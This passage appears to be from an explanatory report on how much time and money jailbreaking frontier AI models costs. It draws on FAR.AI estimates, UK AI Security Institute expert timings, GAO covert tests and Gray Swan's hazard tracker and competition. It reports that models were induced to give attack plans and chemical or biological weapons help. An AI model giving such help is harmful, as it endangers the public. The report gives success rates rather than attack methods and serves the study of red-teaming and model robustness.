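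Access controls can add costs that FAR.AI's figures leave out. Companies ban accounts that misuse their models, but Gleave considers bans weak because attackers can buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit. Suppose a company requires a $20 deposit for each new account and closes an account after 50 flagged attempts. At the rates above, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 takes about 635 attempts, so an attacker would use up 13 accounts and $260 in deposits, over four times the $58 for the search itself.

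Governments have also asked companies to restrict access to their newest models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the US government's request. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Restrictions like these keep most attackers from trying a jailbreak, however well the model would resist one.

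### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold increase in that time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, gives the times for this comparison and two others. The institute has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

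| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Model release, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes for other harms | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Provider, latest models | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The second row best separates the causes. Both cases use the same model, so its size and general capability can't explain the 30-fold difference in working time. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in guarding against a narrow set of biological requests, through separate classifiers and additional training. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

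Part of the 40-fold increase may reflect only that the developer had dealt with a known attack. The testers used a public attack they already knew on the older model, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. The seven hours on the newer model seem to include a search for a new one. That delay still matters to anyone who wants to use the model for harm, but it could disappear if someone published the new jailbreak.

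Davies also compared capability with robustness in a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies concludes that effort and investment have driven the improvement more than greater intelligence has. Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship between capability and resistance, but only after leaving out four heavily safety-tuned models.

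Expert time can cost more than the computation. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten minutes costs about $17 and seven hours costs $700. Gleave's estimate for the best-defended products could be read as three 40-hour weeks, which would cost $12,000. He says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open model, which would cost a few hundred dollars. An attacker who downloads a model can remove or ignore any filters around it, so the difference in cost reflects access as well as training.

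### One harmful answer without a universal jailbreak

Many attackers don't need a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. In covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained a feasible attack plan from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO assigned each product one of two scenarios at random and anonymised the results, so the tests don't show which product took the most effort to break.

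The GAO result is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. GAO needed one plan from each product, while FAR.AI required success on three quarters of a broad set of requests. The products' models had probably also changed between the two tests. Similarly, Franco's fixed disguises drew a few harmful answers from Claude Fable 5, although none of FAR.AI's combinations was a universal jailbreak for it.

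### Models from late 2026

Results for newer models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column converts these chances into the average number of attempts needed for one success, assuming every attempt is equally likely to work.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological | Average attempts per success (chemical, biological) |
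|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 71, 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 43, 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 18, 16 |

At 40 cents an attempt, one harmful answer would cost less than $30 on any of these models. These prices can't be compared with FAR.AI's, which are for a universal jailbreak, because a single success is much easier to find. All three models were easier to break on biological requests than on chemical ones, while FAR.AI found the reverse for Gemini and Grok. The choice of requests and attacks may therefore matter as much as the domain.

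Gray Swan also ran a public competition from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded overall, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke a model, but they averaged 133 successes each. Jailbreaking these models would therefore be much harder for a typical person, and much easier for a skilled one, than the average rate suggests.
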